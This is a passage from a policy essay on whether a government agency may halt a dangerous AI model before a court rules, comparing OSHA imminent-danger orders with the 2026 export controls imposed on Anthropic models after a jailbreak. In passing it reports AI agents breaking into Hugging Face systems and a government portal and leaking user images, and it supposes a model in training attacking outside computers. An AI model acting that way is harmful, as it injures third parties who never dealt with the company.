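On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It opposes a general pause but proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei offers it as an early outline, so there is no statutory language yet to compare with section 13. The plan goes further than the October draft in one respect, because Amodei writes that federal law should mostly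 be a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That fits poorly with the October draft, which would stop states from suspending dangerous models.

Amodei also wants a legal waiting period before a company can use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A waiting period would make emergency orders less necessary. If evaluators found a problem in the first week, the government would have time to go to court before the period ended. OSHA doesn't get that time with a trench, because nobody has to tell the agency before digging one.

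### The Commerce Department acts first

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced AI models. The order stated that its testing section did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* gives the sequence of events. Anthropic released Fable with safeguards against misuse, and within days officials learned of a jailbreak that got around some of them. They demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable. When it did not, the government barred everyone who was not a "US person" from using Fable or a second Anthropic model. The company couldn't check its users' status, so it had to withdraw both models for everyone.

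Officials approached Anthropic before imposing the controls, so it had some chance to object, but there was no public hearing. The administration acted "without any public explanation", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Hyperdimensional compares this with the Food and Drug Administration, which must explain in writing why it has rejected a drug. A company can appeal the agency's decisions, eventually to a court.

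Anthropic's prospects in court were poor too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the rules that normally let a company challenge an agency's action as unreasonable. Anthropic could still have argued that the controls violated the Constitution, but that is usually harder to prove. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days, whereas the Senate's 1970 bill would have limited an official's order to 72 hours.

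The episode shows that an agency can stop a model quickly even after the developer has refused a request. But nobody outside the dispute knows how serious the jailbreak was, so outsiders can't tell whether the government prevented a disaster or removed a useful product for almost three weeks over a minor fault.

Anthropic also has a good reason to want a judge involved. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in retaliation for criticizing the administration, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But the following month, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The dispute also involved a different department and a different power than emergency orders against AI would. Still, supporters of such orders can't offer the reassurance Senator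 Williams gave in 1970, when he defended administrative shutdown orders and told the Senate that his committee had heard of no abuse.

### How well the comparison fits

Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted judges to be able to rule quickly on an urgent danger, much as the law already allows for workplace and chemical hazards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with advanced AI could be permanent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, added that section 13 already comes close to stopping the work first and arguing later, because a judge can issue an order without notifying the employer.

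He is right about the wording of section 13, but in practice the inspector's managers and the department's lawyers have to agree to seek a court order before a judge hears the request. Neither man took the comparison further, though it works well in some respects and badly in others.

#### Speed

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the government took 24 hours to get a court order, as one OSHA official estimated in 1990, getting the order would take almost 2,500 times as long as carrying it out. An agency order would therefore remove nearly all of the delay between detecting the danger and stopping it, compared with seven of the seventeen hours in the trench example.

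A model can also do more damage while lawyers seek a court order. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that in 2026, 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems acting on their own) broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents like these could attack many other companies in the time it takes a lawyer to finish a sworn statement.

But the 35 seconds applies to a company that wants to stop a job on its own computers. It doesn't include the time it takes to notice the problem, and it doesn't cover copies of the model running elsewhere. A company that has noticed an attack like this one also has good reason to halt it without an order, just as most employers take workers out of danger when an inspector asks. The order matters when the company disagrees. In 1988, about 30 of the more than 2,000 dangers OSHA encountered were unresolved. The first widely known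 demand to withdraw an AI model ended in a refusal. That is one case in an unusually hostile relationship, but it suggests that refusals could be more common in an industry where a single product is worth billions of dollars.

The government could also make the court route faster for AI than it is for OSHA. OSHA oversees millions of workplaces, so it cannot prepare a lawsuit against each one in advance. But only a "handful of companies" build the most advanced models, as one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors put it, so the Commerce Department could draft most of the papers beforehand and arrange for a judge to be on call. If a company has announced a release date, the department may have weeks to make its case. As with the unsupported trench whose crew isn't due until Thursday, a court order should usually be fast enough.

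#### Harm that nobody can undo

A worker's death is irreversible too, so Mowshowitz's distinction is really about scale. In the earlier trench example, waiting cost 0.002 expected deaths an hour. Now suppose a model has only a one-in-a-million chance each hour of causing a disaster that kills 50,000 people. Waiting then costs 0.05 expected deaths an hour, or 25 times as much. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

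A judge applying section 13's test would probably stop the work in the trench but not act against the AI model, because a disaster that unlikely can't "reasonably" be expected. The government lost at Dayton Tire partly for a similar reason. An imminence test works well for dangers that are likely and fairly small, but poorly for unlikely catastrophes, even when waiting to act on them risks more harm.

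Congress could let the judge weigh the likelihood of harm together with its severity, but no one can measure a one-in-a-million chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. An official who could act on such a guess could halt almost any model at almost any time. Requiring concrete evidence, such as a failed test or an escape, would miss a few real dangers but would give the company evidence it could dispute.

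The argument for acting before a full hearing also depends on which activity the government wants to stop. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and no later order will get them all back. The argument is therefore much stronger just before a company publishes weights than it is for most training runs, which the government can still stop a day later.

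#### Evidence and secrecy

A jailbreak is much harder for a judge to assess than an unsupported trench. Officials need to know what the jailbreak lets people do, how easily others could repeat it, and whether rival models have the same weakness. Hyperdimensional argues that the officials who handled the June dispute lacked the time and technical background to answer these questions well, and that they were prejudiced against the company. A judge would be more neutral but probably no better informed.

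The "cabined discretion" option in Anthropic's June framework would simplify the evidence by letting an agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. For example, the company might have failed to publish a required risk report, or an outside evaluator might have found a significant danger of catastrophe. A judge can check either of those quickly. But the agency could not act if the evaluator missed the danger. Under the October draft, a company could pay its own evaluator, and evaluators would need no license. Mowshowitz warns that this evaluator may be the government's only source of information inside the company.

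Secrecy makes this worse. The crew can see the trench wall, and section 13 requires the inspector to tell them about the danger. But outsiders may not know that a dangerous model exists if the company uses it only internally. The government can't always publish its evidence, because a full description of a jailbreak would teach people how to use it. That doesn't justify giving no reasons, since the department could give the company and the judge a complete account in private and publish a short summary.

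#### The cost of a wrong halt

In 1970 Representative Sikes warned that a 72-hour closure could ruin a business. A mistaken order against a popular model could interrupt the work of millions of people outside the dispute, including some in hospitals or on emergency lines. The damage can outlast the order. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to act first, thinks the June shutdown permanently harmed relations with allies and the reputation of American technology as dependable.

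Stopping a training run is less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already use. The company can normally save its progress and resume later, so it loses time and pays for idle computers. Parekh reports that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, so it is hard to believe that a three-day order would destroy a company of that size. A sudden delay is harder to manage than a planned one, and a competitor might gain from it. Still, it would make sense for Congress to require stronger evidence for an order withdrawing a model already in use than for one pausing a model in training.

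#### People who can't walk away

The OSH Act mainly protects people who are at the workplace. They can complain, ask for an inspection and, in the worst cases, refuse to do the work. The victims of an AI incident, however, may have no connection with the company. LawAI describes OpenAI agents leaking 53 ChatGPT users' images and breaking into a nonpublic Medicare portal run by the Australian government. The people affected had no chance to avoid the danger and presumably learned of it afterwards, if at all.

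The biggest weakness in the comparison is that workers had at least a poor alternative while they waited for OSHA, so Congress could tolerate some delay. Most people threatened by a dangerous AI model have no alternative, which favors letting an agency act before it gets a court order. Section 13(d) lets workers sue to make OSHA act, and Congress could let people threatened by a model sue the Commerce Department in the same way. But they would rarely have the evidence, and the Maid-Rite workers lost even though they had seen the conditions themselves.

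### Whether AI staff can refuse

The company's own employees are the most likely to notice the danger, but the OSHA regulation upheld in *Whirlpool* usually can't help them because the danger is to other people.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects employees who disclose dangers but not those who refuse to do dangerous work. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would also protect people who report problems. Anthropic proposes a ban on retaliation against people who report in good faith, but its proposal doesn't include a right to refuse work.

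Another California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, partly fills the gap by forbidding employers to punish a worker for refusing to take part in illegal activity. If a statute requires a safety test before release, an engineer who refuses to release the model without it may be protected. But the section doesn't protect an engineer who still thinks the model is deadly after the company has done everything the law requires. It would cover more refusals if Congress and the states imposed more safety duties on AI companies.

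Even reporting a concern can be risky. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

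The public accounts don't settle who is right, and the dispute was about sharing information, not refusing work. But it does expose a gap in SB 53, which doesn't list private evaluators like METR as recipients. A company can reasonably want to control its secrets, but if the government is going to rely on outside evaluators to detect an emergency, employees need to know what they can safely tell those evaluators.

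A right to refuse would be worth adding for staff who reasonably believe a task could cause mass casualties. It couldn't replace a government order, though, because the company could give the task to somebody else, as the contractor can at the trench.

### A short order, then a judge

The two routes can be combined. One option in Anthropic's June framework would let an agency impose "provisional remedies" in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. These remedies would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. This is close to the 72-hour power the Senate approved in 1970, and the safeguards senators added then, along with some that states use now, would suit it well.

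Suppose that at six on a Friday evening, an evaluator finds that a model in training is breaking into outside computers. The company insists that the activity is a harmless test and keeps the training run going. The evaluator calls the Commerce Department. A Senate-confirmed official reviews the evidence and at eight signs an order to stop that run, with a page explaining the danger. The company must stop the run at once or face a large fine, but it can keep its other models running. The order expires at eight on Monday evening unless a judge has heard both sides and agreed to continue it.

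The law would need to bar the department from issuing a second order on the same evidence. Otherwise the department could keep a model offline for months with successive three-day orders. The order should also protect employees who carry it out, as the Senate's bill protected workers who left a dangerous place on the Secretary's instructions. The judge should weigh the harm of halting the job against the harm of letting it run.

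The October draft would not produce this result even if Congress added a short order to it. Stanciuc reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk, so the evaluator in this example could legally wait until Monday evening to call. That delay is as long as the order would last, and shortening the reporting deadline wouldn't give the government any new power over companies.

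### The case against it

Some critics would object to letting an official stop an AI model before a judge has ruled. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed an earlier bill with emergency powers, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*. A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it occurs, and American courts rarely allow one. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the First Amendment as one of the main legal risks for laws that restrict the release of AI models or research, but concludes that careful rules can survive.

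The objection is much stronger against an order that stops a company from publishing research, or perhaps a model's weights, than against one that stops agents from breaking into a computer. The combined design also resembles what the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor could hold up a film only briefly, and had to go to court promptly and prove the case there. Courts haven't settled whether a model counts as speech, but an order that expired within days would be easier to defend than the open-ended controls of June.

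Three days may also be too short for a judge to understand the evidence. Judge Leonard ruled on Dayton Tire's machines a month after OSHA's citation, and those machines were much simpler than an AI model. A judge who is still unsure when the three days end might extend the order out of caution, which would make the review nearly worthless, or let it lapse while the danger remained. Experienced technical advisers to the court would help, and so would allowing one short extension, though each extra day that makes the order more useful in a real emergency would also do more harm if the order was a mistake.

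Senior approval is also a weaker safeguard for emergency AI orders than it was for OSHA orders in 1970. Senators then worried that a local inspector might act rashly, so it made sense to make a presidential appointee responsible. In June 2026, White House officials were among the people judging the jailbreak. Having a more senior politician sign the order doesn't help much if the worry is that politicians will punish a company they dislike. A written finding from a career technical official, which the appointee could not rewrite, might help more.

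The hardest abuse to prevent is a threat that never becomes an order. An official could privately tell a company to withdraw a model or face a shutdown on Friday. If the company gave in, there would be no written reasons and nothing for a judge to review. OSHA's inspectors also get most of their results by asking, but a contractor told that a trench is unsafe can inspect it, whereas an AI company may not know whether the official has found a real danger or wants something else. Requiring the department to record every such request and report it to Congress would discourage some of these threats.

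Requiring a judge's approval first would reduce the problem but wouldn't remove it, since the government could still threaten to sue or to use export controls. Even a well-prepared court could be too slow to stop an attack already in progress or a company about to publish its model's weights, so a short agency order is easiest to justify in those two situations. For most planned releases and training runs, the government could go to court first and lose little by waiting.
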